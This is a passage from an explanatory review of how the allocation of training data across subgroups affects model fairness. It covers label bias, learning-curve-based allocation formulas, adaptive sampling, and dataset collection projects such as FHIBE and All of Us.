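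Suppose one number in the embedding is low for 50% of ill men, medium for 30% and high for 20%. For ill women, the figures are 40%, 30% and 30%. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ × (0.10 + 0 + 0.10) = 0.10. The researchers calculate this distance for every number in the embedding, using 50 bins instead of three, and average the results.

An example with coloured handwritten digits illustrates the idea. A model has to classify each digit as odd or even. The answer doesn't depend on colour, so the model's embeddings for red and green digits overlap, and training on one colour is enough for both. The answer does depend on the digit's shape, so a model trained mostly on low digits does worse on high ones.

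They also prove a limit on how much allocation can matter. The theorem concerns yes-or-no classifiers and makes these assumptions:

- Both models use the same fixed embeddings, and only the final classifier differs.
- Their training sets differ only in subgroup allocation.
- Testers use the same test population for both.
- For each label, the total variation distance between the two subgroups' embeddings is at most ε.

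Then for either subgroup g:

|Acc₁(g) − Acc₂(g)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc₁ − Acc₂|

Acc₁(g) is the first model's accuracy on subgroup g, and Acc₁ is its overall accuracy. If the subgroups look nearly alike to the model, changing the mixture can't change a subgroup's accuracy by much more than it changes overall accuracy. For example, if ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by one percentage point, a subgroup's accuracy can change by at most five.

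The proof uses the fact that a final classifier divides all possible embeddings into a "yes" region and a "no" region. If the distance is at most ε, the shares of the two subgroups that fall in any region differ by at most ε. Each model's accuracy on a subgroup is therefore within ε of its overall accuracy, so the difference between two models' accuracies on a subgroup is within 2ε of the difference between their overall accuracies.

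The theorem shows that low separation limits the effect of allocation, but it does not show that high separation guarantees an effect. The researchers' measurements are also weaker than the theorem requires, because two subgroups can match on each number separately and still differ in how the numbers combine. The support for using separation as a predictor therefore comes mainly from experiments.

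The most useful of these experiments tested two large models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each already trained on more than a million radiology images. Alloula and colleagues first measured separation, which was highest for imaging attributes, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. They therefore predicted that allocation would matter in the same order. Balancing the data by X-ray view or procedure (portable or fixed scanner) raised average subgroup accuracy by two to three points, while balancing by sex or race hardly changed it. Across all attributes, the correlation between separation and the effect of allocation was between 0.60 and 0.95.

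They also penalised separation during training to try to show that it causes the effect. The average effect of allocation on accuracy fell from one point to zero, but overall accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.7%. The penalty may have removed useful information along with the separation, so this is weaker evidence than the successful prediction.

Alloula and colleagues warn that their results depend on coarse groups. The balance of narrower ethnic groups might still matter even if the balance of White and non-White patients makes no difference. Small samples also make separation look larger than it is. In the skin data, where one group had only 60 test images, even random splits had a distance above 0.25.

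A severe shortage could cause the opposite error, because a model trained on very few members of a group may not have learned what distinguishes them. Separation stayed roughly constant across allocations in these experiments, which is reassuring, but the starting models had already been trained on both subgroups.

### Missing examples and wrong labels

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* compares a shortage of examples with label bias. The researchers removed 20%, 80% or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data. Separately, they kept the whole group but changed 20%, 80% or all of its positive labels to negative. They left the test data unchanged. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, in *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, summarise the results. The table shows the gap in sensitivity between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, in percentage points:

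| Prediction and disadvantaged group | Original data | 80% removed | All removed | 20% of positives mislabelled | All positives mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, women | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Income, unmarried people | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Reoffending, Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Local crime rate, non-White communities | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Employment, non-White people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
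| Credit risk, people aged 25 or under | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Chest disease, women | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin disease, darker skin | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in only two rows, income for women and chest disease, while mislabelling 20% of positives did so in four. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the field overemphasises underrepresentation in training data, though the longer paper warns against using this conclusion to justify neglecting inclusion.

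The conclusion depends partly on the choice of data. Six of the eight rows apply simple models to tables of recorded facts, such as education and criminal history, and those facts may relate to the outcome in much the same way in both groups. Some tests were also too noisy to detect moderate changes. For credit risk, the standard deviation across runs was 13 points, nearly twice the gap.

The result also depends on the fairness measure. The study used the gaps in sensitivity, in how often the model predicts "yes", and in balanced accuracy. When measured by balanced accuracy, shortage also had a significant effect on the skin images. The model went from one point more accurate for people with darker skin to three points less accurate when only 20% of their images were missing.

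All three measures depend on the model's cut-off. Only 7% of unmarried people in the income data were high earners, compared with 45% of married people. A model trained without unmarried people would probably predict high incomes more often, which would raise its sensitivity for them without making it better at ranking them. This may explain why the gap for unmarried people shrank when the researchers removed them from the training data. AUROC, which Larrazabal and colleagues used in their X-ray experiment, measures only ranking, so it would separate the two effects.

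The two kinds of damage are also hard to compare in size. In predictions of women's incomes, removing every woman from the training data did as much harm as mislabelling one high-earning woman in five. The "clean" labels were those in the original datasets, which may already have been biased.

The study also suggests that with 20% of positives mislabelled, it can be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of training. Leaving it out reduced the sensitivity gap in six of the eight rows, but in five of those six the reduction was smaller than its standard deviation. The exception was unmarried people, whose removal also reduced the gap when the labels were unchanged.

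### Why wrong labels harm some groups more

Label bias did the most damage where the other features revealed who belonged to the group. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, found the same in medical images. They labelled 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy and measured the effect on accuracy for 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. They found no significant loss of accuracy where a classifier guessing the group from the image had an AUROC below 0.9. Above that level, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy the easier it was to recognise.

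Jones and Glocker explain that if a model can recognise the group with wrong labels, it can learn a separate rule for that group that reproduces the errors. If it can't recognise the group, it has to use one rule for everyone, and the other group's correct labels outweigh the errors.

A group that a model can easily recognise does not necessarily need its own training examples. In the chest X-ray collection that Alloula and colleagues used, a classifier can identify a patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.986, yet changing the sex ratio hardly affected accuracy. Knowing a patient's sex does little to help a model detect fluid around the lungs, though it would help the model match the training labels if those for women were systematically wrong.

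### When a gap survives balancing

Larrazabal and colleagues found that networks did better on women when the training data included women. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, used the same two collections of chest X-rays, NIH and CheXpert, to test whether including women would close the gap in performance between the sexes. They trained networks on datasets that were 0%, 50% or 100% women, and kept only one image per patient so that people with many scans would not dominate the data.

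The share of women in the training data often affected the performance gap between men and women, but did not fully explain it. In the NIH data, the network detected collapsed lungs better in men even when it had trained only on women. In CheXpert, it did better on women regardless of the ratio of women to men in the training data. If anatomy were the main cause, the gap should have favored the same sex in both datasets.

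Weng and colleagues also tested whether breast tissue was obscuring the lungs. They cropped out the lower two-fifths of every image, but the gap remained. Then they trained networks on each collection and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH images, whichever collection the networks were trained on. This suggests that the cause lies in the NIH test data, perhaps wrong labels or a different mix of patients, and that extra training images of women would not fix it.

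Chest drains, the shortcut described earlier, are one possible cause of the gap between the sexes that Weng and colleagues found. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found signs of that shortcut in both collections. If drains are more common among one sex in a collection, they could create such a gap there, but this does not establish that they caused this one.

These results are compatible with Larrazabal's, because adding images of women can improve a model's performance on women without raising it to the level of its performance on men.

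### How both findings can be true

In several of the same studies, accuracy on a subgroup depended heavily on having data from that subgroup. Allocating more of the training data to the subgroup raised accuracy by nearly 13 points for skin photographs from one source, and by more than nine points for comments grouped by whether they mentioned sexual orientation. In both cases, the evidence for the right answer probably differs between the subgroups, so examples from one are a poor substitute for examples from the other.

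The benefit of adding data also depends on how much is already available. In the income data, removing 80% of the women widened the gap by one point, and removing the rest widened it by another 12. The remaining fifth was apparently enough to learn from. Alloula and colleagues found that changes in allocation had about twice as much effect near 0% and 100% as over the whole range. A study that starts with thousands of examples of a group can therefore find no benefit from adding more, even if a developer with none would see a large benefit.

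In a fixed-size experiment, every added example from one subgroup replaces one from the other. If accuracy stays the same as the mix changes, the two kinds of example are equally useful, and a larger dataset might still improve performance for both subgroups.

### Plotting performance against subgroup share

*Can Improved Data Representation Support AI for Health Equity?* (Vethman, Bouwman and Veenman, 2025) turns these distinctions into two plots. It uses data from Lifelines, a long-term study of 167,729 people in the northern Netherlands, to predict who would develop diabetes or cardiovascular disease within about five to eight years.

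Their representation association plot keeps the training set's size and disease rate fixed and varies only the subgroup's share. To draw it, a developer:

1. Samples equal numbers from both subgroups, with the same proportion of ill people in each.
2. Sets aside part of this sample for testing.
3. Trains models on mixtures with 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100% from one subgroup.
4. Plots each model's AUROC separately for the two subgroups, and repeats the process with new samples to show the uncertainty.

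Flat lines that overlap mean that the model serves both subgroups equally well, whatever the mixture. Flat lines with a space between them mean that the model serves one subgroup better than the other, and that changing the mixture would not fix this. If the lines slope in opposite directions and cross, each subgroup benefits from more of its own data.

For cardiovascular disease, the lines for people under and over 50 crossed. Performance on older people improved until they made up about half the training data, then levelled off. The lines for men and women were flat with a gap between them, as were those for people with and without higher education. In this dataset, there was therefore a reason to target data collection by age, but not by sex or education.

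A representation expansion plot shows how performance changes as the amount of data from each subgroup grows. The developer trains a model on every combination of, say, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of each subgroup's records, then plots performance for each subgroup as a surface. The surfaces show whether adding one group's data helps, harms or makes no difference to the other. For diabetes, data from either age group improved performance for both, so the priority would be a larger dataset overall.

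Adding younger people's records made logistic regression, a simple model, worse at detecting cardiovascular disease in older people, but it did not make a more flexible model built from decision trees worse. Model bias would produce this pattern, and Vethman and colleagues recommend that developers who use logistic regression use a separate model for older people.

### An order for the tests

Developers can combine these methods, starting with the problems that would make later tests misleading:

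1. Check the labels. Ask specialists to relabel a sample of the subgroup's records, including some from the test set, without seeing the original labels. Every later test treats the labels as correct.
2. Look for another attribute behind the gap. Compare men and women among patients with a chest drain, for example, and then among those without one. If the gap disappears, extra data from women is unlikely to be the remedy.
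3. Draw a learning curve by retraining with a quarter and then half of the subgroup's records. If its error is still falling when all the records are included, more data should help.
4. Draw the association plot to see whether the new data needs to come from the subgroup. If there are many attributes to test, measure latent separation and start with the most separated ones.
5. If the curves are flat, try a more flexible model, a feature that identifies the group, or a separate model. Separate models can backfire with small groups. When Chen and colleagues tried them, errors rose for both groups because each model had fewer examples.
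6. If the gap remains, find where it is widest, as Chen and colleagues did with managers, and try recording something new for a small sample of those people.
7. Before paying for a large collection, buy a small batch of whatever data the tests favour and compare the improvement with the forecast.

Some subgroups are too small for most of these tests. Only 1.3% of Lifelines participants were non-Western migrants, too few for Vethman and colleagues to estimate how the model treated them, let alone whether more data would help. With so few records, flat or erratic curves are little help in identifying the cause. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* recommends giving testing priority over training when carefully labelled records are scarce, so the first data a developer collects for such a group should usually go into a test set.

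## Deciding how many examples each subgroup needs

If a subgroup's learning curve is still falling, a developer can use it to decide how many examples the subgroup needs. In the earlier invented example, lowering the error rate for teenagers from 20% to 12% would take about 25,000 examples. For people over 80, no number of examples would lower the error rate below 19%.

Most budgets have to cover several groups, so more examples of one group mean fewer of another. To compare ways of splitting the total, Rolf and colleagues model the error of each group g as:

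error ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

- **σ² × n_g^(−p)** is the error due to having few examples from the group itself. Here n_g is the number of those examples, σ² sets the size of this error, and p sets how fast it falls. If p is 1, twice as many examples halve it. If p is 0.5, halving it takes four times as many.
- **τ² × n^(−q)** is the error that shrinks as the whole dataset, n, grows, whichever group the new examples come from.
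- **δ** is the floor, called c in the learning-curve formula.

Suppose a model predicts pay in two regions. Education raises pay by the same amount in both, but pay is lower in one region at every level of education. The model can use records from either region to estimate the effect of education, which belongs to the τ² term. It needs a region's own records to estimate that region's overall pay level, which belongs to the σ² term. If the groups made no difference to the prediction, σ² would be zero and any split of the records between them would work equally well.

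### The split with the lowest total error

Overall error is the sum of the groups' errors, each weighted by the group's population share, γ. If the total number of examples is fixed, the τ² and δ terms are the same for every split, so the developer only has to minimise the sum of γσ² / n_g^p over the groups.

One more example from a group reduces that sum by about pγσ² / n_g^(p+1). At the best split, this gain must be equal for all groups. Otherwise the developer could lower the total by swapping an example from a group with a small gain for one from a group with a larger gain. Setting the gains equal makes n_g^(p+1) proportional to γσ², so each group's best allocation is:

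α ∝ (γσ²)^(1/(p+1))

Suppose the groups make up 10% and 90% of the population, σ² is the same for both and p is 1. The exponent is then ½, and the square roots of 0.1 and 0.9 are about 0.316 and 0.949. The small group should supply 0.316 / (0.316 + 0.949), or 25% of the data. Other values give other answers:

| σ² of the small group | p | Best allocation for a 10% group |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the large group's | 1 | 25% |
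| Same | 0.5 | 19% |
| Same | 0.1 | 12% |
| Four times as large | 1 | 40% |
| One-ninth as large | 1 | 10% |

Even a developer who cares only about overall accuracy should oversample a minority, because returns diminish as a group's sample grows. In a sample of 1,000 that matches the population, the small group has 100 examples and the large one has 900. With p at 1, another example from the small group lowers that group's error by 81 times as much as another example from the large group lowers the large group's error. The small group has one-ninth the weight in overall error, so its extra example still lowers overall error by nine times as much.

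The table below shows the error due to scarcity with σ² set at 10 for both groups:

| Examples (small, large) | Small group | Large group | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 900 | 10% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 250, 750 | 4% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| 500, 500 | 2% | 2% | 2.0% |

In this case, sampling groups in proportion to their population shares gives the same overall error as sampling them equally, and the best split lies between the two. Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that, for any number of groups that differ only in population share, every group of average size or smaller should get at least its population share of the data.

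### When the aim is worst-group accuracy

In this example, the equal split minimises the highest error of any group, because it brings both groups to 2%. The small group would need 80% of the examples if its σ² were four times as large.

The floor, δ, now matters too. Suppose σ² is the same for both groups but the small group's floor is five points higher, perhaps because its records lack a useful measurement. The split with the lowest overall error is still 250 and 750, which gives error rates of 9% and 1.3%. To minimise the worst group's error, the developer would have to take about 839 of the 1,000 examples from the small group, which would give both groups an error rate of 6.2%. The small group's error falls by about three points, the large group's rises by about five, and overall error rises from 2.1% to 6.2%. The formula gives the size of this trade-off, but whether to accept it is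 a value judgement.

### Five datasets

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, letting p differ between groups:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Groups, with the first one's population share | Fitted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 | Whether the thing in a photograph moves by air or land | Animals (10%, set by the researchers), vehicles | 0.47, 0.54 |
| ISIC | Whether a skin lesion is malignant | Aged 55 and over (43%), under 55 | 0.20, 0.13 |
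| Goodreads | The rating that goes with a book review | History (38%), fantasy (62%) | 0.07, 0.02 |
| Mooc | Whether an online student earns a certificate | Secondary education or less (16%), more | 0.14, 0.07 |
| Adult | Whether income exceeds $50,000 | Women (50%), men | 0.02, 0.21 |

Most of these exponents are far below 1. With p at 0.2, halving the error due to a group's own scarcity takes 32 times as many examples, and with p at 0.1 it takes about 1,000 times as many. A low p also brings the best split closer to population shares, so the case for oversampling is strongest where adding a group's own data reduces this error quickly, as in CIFAR-4. The exponents also differ between groups in the same dataset, whereas the simple rule for the best split assumes they are equal. A developer can still find the best split numerically, but it then depends on the size of the dataset.

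They also varied each group's share of the data while keeping the total fixed. For the photographs, overall error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the data. For skin lesions, it rose when patients aged 55 and over made up less than 20%. Between such extremes, overall error hardly changed in any of the datasets, but the errors for individual groups could change considerably. A developer can therefore often give a badly served group a larger share of the data without raising overall error much.

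A model for skin lesions did better without one of its data sources, even though the formula implies that extra data never hurt. That source, a study called SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all of its images were benign. Leaving it out raised AUROC from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other sources.

### Learning the split from a pilot sample

A developer can estimate σ², p and δ from a small pilot sample before collecting the full training set. Rolf and colleagues tested this on the book reviews. They drew 2,500 reviews from each genre, trained models on many subsets of them and fitted the formula to the results. They then used the fitted formula to choose the split that would minimise the higher of the two genres' predicted errors, and drew a new training set with that split. They did this with ten different pilot samples and four sizes of training set.

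On average, the pilot's split gave a lower worst-group error than either an equal split or population shares, at every size and without raising overall error. But individual pilots gave very different advice:

| New reviews | Recommended share for one genre, across ten pilots | Best share in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.0002 to 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 to 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 20,000 | 0.00005 to 0.14 | 0.03 |
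| 40,000 | 0.00002 to 0.82 | 0.07 |

For the largest set, the curves fitted to one pilot gave an allocation of less than one review from that genre, while those fitted to another gave 32,800. Many combinations of σ², p and δ fit a short stretch of curve about equally well but diverge beyond it. Rolf and colleagues advise particular caution when the new dataset is much larger than the pilot, and here it was eight times as large. A developer who needs 40,000 examples would probably do better to collect 5,000 first, then refit the curves and revise the split.

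### Neyman's rule for surveys

Survey statisticians worked on a similar problem long before machine learning. In *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, Neyman (1934) considered how to divide a fixed number of interviews among parts of a population that he called strata. Fienberg and Tanur (1995) describe a dispute over who first reached some basic results in sampling theory, but they consider Neyman's paper pivotal in turning the mathematics into usable plans for large surveys.

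According to *Neyman Allocation, only exact* (2020), a sample for estimating a population's average should draw from each stratum in proportion to the stratum's size multiplied by the standard deviation of the answers within it. If a stratum has 10% of the population and its incomes have three times the standard deviation of incomes in the rest, it should supply 0.1 × 3 / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9), or 25%, of the interviews. If the standard deviations are equal, it should supply 10%.

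The formula for training data gives 25% in that last case (with p at 1) because its goal differs from a survey's. A small stratum's uncertainty matters less in a survey because an overestimate in one stratum can cancel an underestimate in another, whereas a model's mistakes on one group never cancel its mistakes on another. Neyman's rule is better suited to building a test set. Rolf and colleagues show that a tester who wants the most precise estimate of a fixed model's overall error should sample each group in proportion to its population share times the standard deviation of the model's errors on it. That test set would be poorly suited to measuring a small group by itself.

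Dividing γσ² by the cost of an example before taking the root makes the training formula account for price. If p is 1 and each example from the 10% group costs four times as much as any other, that group should supply 14% of the examples instead of 25%, which would use 40% of the budget.

### Collecting from the group that is doing worst

A developer can also avoid forecasting and let the model's current errors guide each purchase. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, repeat three steps:

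1. Measure the model's error on each group, using examples held back for that purpose.
2. Collect a labelled example from the group with the highest error.
3. Update the model with it and return to the first step.

For models such as logistic regression, the worst group's expected error provably approaches the lowest achievable level. Part of the excess error shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so taking four times as many steps halves it. The rest depends on how accurately the held-back examples measure each group's error, so having very few of them for one group can misdirect the whole process.

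In *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021) found that always sampling the group with the highest measured error often led to the wrong mix, because an unlucky early measurement could make a badly served group look well served. Their method adds a margin to each group's measured error, with larger margins for groups with fewer examples, and regularly samples any group whose number of examples has fallen too far behind. On the UTKFace photographs, a model that classified faces as male or female was least accurate for Asian people, who appeared in 14% of the images. Adaptive sampling gave clearly higher worst-group accuracy than sampling the groups equally or in the dataset's natural proportions.

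Adaptive collection works well when the worst-served group is short of data. If that group's errors are mostly noise, more data barely reduces them, so the group stays worst served and keeps receiving most of the new examples. Suppose the developer with the teenagers and the people over 80 can collect 3,000 more examples, and both groups start at an error rate of 20%. Adaptive collection would take about 2,900 of the examples from people over 80, because the teenagers' error falls so quickly that they are seldom the worst-served group. Both groups would end at about 19.5%. If all 3,000 examples came from teenagers, their error would fall to 15% and that of people over 80 would stay at 20%. Adaptive collection therefore leaves the teenagers' error 4.5 points higher in order to lower the other group's by half a point. Wrong labels in a group's data can cause the same problem.

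Shekhar and colleagues saw signs of this in census data, where the worst-served group was white men, who already made up 63% of the records. Even a model trained only on white men could reach only about 80.5% accuracy for them. The adaptive methods kept sampling mainly white men, even though accuracy for the other groups could still have improved.

In *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022) found a more extreme case when they simulated genetic risk scores, which estimate a person's risk of disease from their DNA. They measured a score's performance by the health benefit of treating the people it selected. The simulated scores worked worse for people of European descent at every sample size, so under the rule all the new data came from them, even after the gain from each new sample had fallen almost to zero. Cai and colleagues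 stress that this pattern came from their choice of settings. Real scores tend to work worse for people of African descent, who make up 2% of participants in the genetic studies used to build the scores.

The three papers suggest different fixes. Abernethy and colleagues toss a biased coin before each draw to decide whether to sample from the worst-performing group or the whole population. Shekhar and colleagues check whether a group's accuracy is still rising. They compare every pair of its past measurements, add one if the later figure is higher, subtract one if it is lower, and favour groups with a high total. In a synthetic test, this raised the easier group's accuracy by four points and left the worst group's about the same.

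Cai and colleagues drop the worst-group rule and collect each batch from the group where they expect the largest gain for the money. They estimate that gain from the last few changes in the group's performance. The developer can also give some groups more weight than others. They prove that this method finds the best split between groups if returns diminish and data from one group do not affect the gains from another, as when each group has its own model.

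However, maximising a total can leave a group with nothing. In an invented example, Cai and colleagues divide a budget of 1,000 among four countries to train a model that detects deforestation in satellite images. An image costs 2 in country 3 and 1 elsewhere, and an image from another country is 30% as useful as a local one. In country 2, even local images are only half as useful as local images are in the other countries.

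| Plan | Images from countries 1 to 4 | Performance in countries 1 to 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 19.5, 16.7, 19.5, 19.5 | 18.8 |
| Highest average | 500, 0, 0, 500 | 25.5, 17.3, 17.3, 25.5 | 21.4 |

Country 2 does slightly better with no images of its own, because the money buys more images elsewhere. Country 3 does worse than under the equal plan only because its images are expensive. This matters in practice because hard-to-reach groups usually cost more to sample. A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum for each group or giving the expensive group more weight.

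### Unbalanced mixes that work nearly as well

Developers who lack the data to estimate learning curves often aim for equal numbers from every subgroup. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether full balance is the only good target. They mostly studied four subgroups formed by combining a binary label with one other binary attribute, such as the kind of bird and the background in Waterbirds. They scored models by the average of the four subgroups' accuracies.

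Their theory makes several simplifying assumptions:

- The label and the attribute each have their own part of the embedding, and the two parts vary independently within a subgroup.
- The numbers in each part follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Its centre depends on the value of the label or attribute, and its spread is the same in every subgroup.
- The classifier is linear and has the highest possible accuracy on the training mix.

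Under these assumptions, the mix and two measures of separability determine every subgroup's accuracy. The measures describe how easily a classifier can predict the label and the attribute from the embedding. Pan and colleagues set both to the same moderate value and calculated the score for 117,649 mixes. The balanced mix scored 0.921. One mix in ten, including some very unequal ones, scored 0.918 or higher.

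They then trained real networks on 343 mixes of each of four datasets: versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of car pictures and a set of online comments. Again, many unbalanced mixes matched or beat the balanced one. On Waterbirds, the balanced mix scored 0.953 and the top tenth scored 0.959 to 0.966. Picking the best of 343 results favours lucky runs, but when the researchers repeated the leading mixes with three random seeds, the averages still ranged from 0.954 to 0.965.

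### Which subgroup to add to next

Pan and colleagues also used their formula to find which small change to the mix would raise the average fastest. The developer trains one model, estimates the two separabilities from its accuracy on the four subgroups, moves the mix a small step in the calculated direction and recalculates. Finding the direction takes no further training, whereas Rolf and colleagues' pilot method requires training many models.

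One of their Waterbirds examples shows how the result can differ from balance. The group sizes they report give these shares:

| Subgroup | Starting mix | Mix after following the calculated direction | Full balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of bird, common background | 12.5% | 42% | 25% |
| First kind of bird, rare background | 0.3% | 6% | 25% |
| Second kind of bird, common background | 71.2% | 46% | 25% |
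| Second kind of bird, rare background | 16.0% | 6% | 25% |

In the calculated mix, the two kinds of bird are about equally common on each background. The background therefore gives almost no clue to which kind of bird is shown, which removes the shortcut even though one background is still rare. A developer who started with these 9,000 images and kept all 6,404 from the largest subgroup would need 5,504 new images for this mix, compared with 16,616 for full balance.

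Pan and colleagues started from three unbalanced mixes of each dataset and added data step by step, either in the calculated direction or towards balance. After 15 steps, worst-group accuracy was higher with the calculated direction in all 12 comparisons, by 1.4 to 12.2 percentage points, averaging about 6.5. The advantage in average subgroup accuracy at that point was statistically significant in 7 of the 12, with three runs each. The gap tended to narrow as the researchers added more data, so the main benefit is reaching a given accuracy with fewer new examples.

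These cases are favourable because the researchers picked starting mixes where the theory predicted a large advantage over balancing. From many other mixes, the two directions are similar. On Waterbirds, the calculated direction also beat an adaptation of Rolf and colleagues' method, with a worst-group accuracy of 84.2% against 79.4%. But the adaptation estimated each step by adding a little data to every subgroup in turn and retraining, so this comparison did not test the original pilot method.

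The calculation depends on separability estimates that may be wrong. A cruder version uses only whether each part of the mix should increase or decrease, and its results stayed the same when the researchers raised or lowered the estimates by 10%. The mathematics also becomes harder with more attributes, though a test with eight subgroups worked. Pan and colleagues warn that people could misuse their findings to justify neglecting minorities.

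The theory deals only in proportions, so it would be easy to misapply to a small dataset. It assumes the classifier has already learned everything it can from the training mix, which is never true when the dataset is small. In a set of 200 images, the calculated mix would include only about 12 of each kind of bird on the rare background. At that size, the σ² term in Rolf and colleagues' formula could easily matter more than the mix.

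## Collecting data from underrepresented groups

When a model needs, say, 5,000 more images of a particular group, the developer can recruit people directly, take records from existing sources such as other hospitals or data brokers, or help members of the group build a dataset that they control.

### Recruiting people directly

Recruiters can save money by looking for people who fill several gaps at once. If a dataset has too few single women and too few Asian women, recruiting an Asian woman who is single helps fill both gaps. Shahbazi and colleagues describe a method that repeatedly picks the combination of attributes that fills the most remaining gaps. However, a developer who recruited only single Asian women would reach both minimum counts while learning little about other single women.

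Sony AI recruited participants carefully for its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a set of photographs for testing whether computer-vision models work equally well for different people. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so annotators did not have to guess. The median participant earned 12 times the applicable minimum wage.

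The companies that recruited the participants supplied 28,703 images for about $308,500, or $10.75 each. Sony AI published only 36% of them. It rejected 6,868 for poor quality or not meeting the specifications, 5,855 for problems with consent or copyright forms, and 3,848 because the person who sent the picture might not have been the person in it. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. Each published image therefore cost about $74, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers.

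Good pay may have attracted some of the fraud. The recruiting companies offered more for people who were hard to find, such as older people, which gave others a reason to send in pictures of strangers. The rejected pictures more often showed older people and people with lighter skin. After the main checks, the researchers searched online for pictures of 400 of the remaining participants and found 14 of them. From this, they estimate that about 3.5% of the participants they did not search for were also suspicious.

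Participants in Sony's FHIBE dataset can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. When someone withdraws, Sony publishes a new version without their images and tells everyone who downloaded the old one to delete it, according to Hutiri and Hoag's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025). Withdrawal can't undo research or software already produced with the images.

FHIBE's terms forbid training models on it, except to develop methods for detecting or reducing bias, so nobody has measured whether training on it makes models fairer. Its measured benefit is in diagnosing the causes of bias. Three face-verification models, which check whether two photographs show the same person, were less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she". Xiang and colleagues traced the gap to the greater variety in these people's hairstyles. A developer could therefore make the model less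 sensitive to hairstyle instead of collecting more photographs of women.

FHIBE still has large gaps. Sony AI aimed for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but it collected few images of older people and people with lighter skin. About 45% of the images come from Africa and 4% from Latin America and the Caribbean. Low-income countries supply 0.3%. When the researchers divided people by age, pronouns, detailed ancestry and skin tone, they got 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each, too few to measure a model's accuracy for most of them.

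The recruitment rules excluded minors, anyone who did not pass a short English test, and residents of mainland China, California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. The datasheet gives no reason for excluding the four states, but several of them have strict laws on biometric data. The pictures are also easier than many that a model would have to process in use, since people tend to stand close to the camera and in the centre. Many models did better on FHIBE than on images scraped from the web, so a good score on it may overstate how well a model would work in practice.

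### A national health cohort

Training a medical model takes much more information about each person than a photograph provides. All of Us, run by the US National Institutes of Health, recruits volunteers across the United States and asks them for survey answers, biological samples and access to their health records. The June 2026 release covers more than 747,000 participants, according to NIH (2026). It includes more than 535,000 whole genomes, linked to nearly 482,000 electronic health records.

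This kind of collection is expensive. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 authorised about $1.5 billion over ten years for the wider initiative that includes All of Us. That is roughly $2,000 per current participant, before counting other government funding. The money is also insecure. *NIH unveils world's largest genomics-health database* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the latest release came just as the programme's funding was being cut.

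Participants give separate permission for the use of their health records. They can leave later, but the programme can't withdraw their data from completed studies.

In 2024 the programme reported in *Nature* on its first 245,388 genomes, 77% of which came from people in groups historically underrepresented in medical research. That figure uses a broad definition that includes, for example, people with low incomes. Racial and ethnic minorities made up 46%. The genomes contained more than 275 million previously unreported genetic variants. These data could help to improve genetic risk scores for people of African descent, but the number of new variants does not show that any score has improved.

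All of Us relies on volunteers, who may differ from other members of their group in health, trust in medicine or access to a clinic. At most 65% of the participants in the latest release have both a genome and a linked health record. If people in one group share their records less often, studies that use both will include fewer of them. Developers can also learn little from the cohort about people outside the United States.

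### Choosing which source to query next

Hospitals, agencies and data brokers may already hold the missing records, but buyers often can't choose whose records they get. *Tailoring Data Source Distributions for Fairness-aware Data Integration* (Nargesian, Asudeh and Jagadish, 2021) presents an algorithm that aims to fill a quota for each group from several such sources at the lowest cost. At each step, the algorithm chooses a source, buys a random record from it, and keeps the record if its group's quota is not yet full.

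Shahbazi and colleagues give a small example. A developer needs one woman's record and one man's, and has two sources:

| Source | Price per record | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20% | 80% |
| B | 3 | 40% | 60% |

If only the woman is missing, finding her takes five purchases on average from source A, at a cost of 10, and 2.5 purchases from source B, at a cost of 7.5, so B is better despite its higher price. If only the man is missing, the expected cost is 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 from A and 3 / 0.6 = 5 from B, so A is better.

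When both are missing, the developer adds the price of the first record to the expected cost of whatever will still be missing after it:

start with A: 2 + 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 7.5 = 8.5

start with B: 3 + 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 7.5 = 8.5

The two choices are equally good. The same calculation works for larger quotas if the developer starts from nearly full quotas and works backwards, but the table it requires soon becomes unmanageable. Four groups with quotas of 250 each would need about four billion entries.

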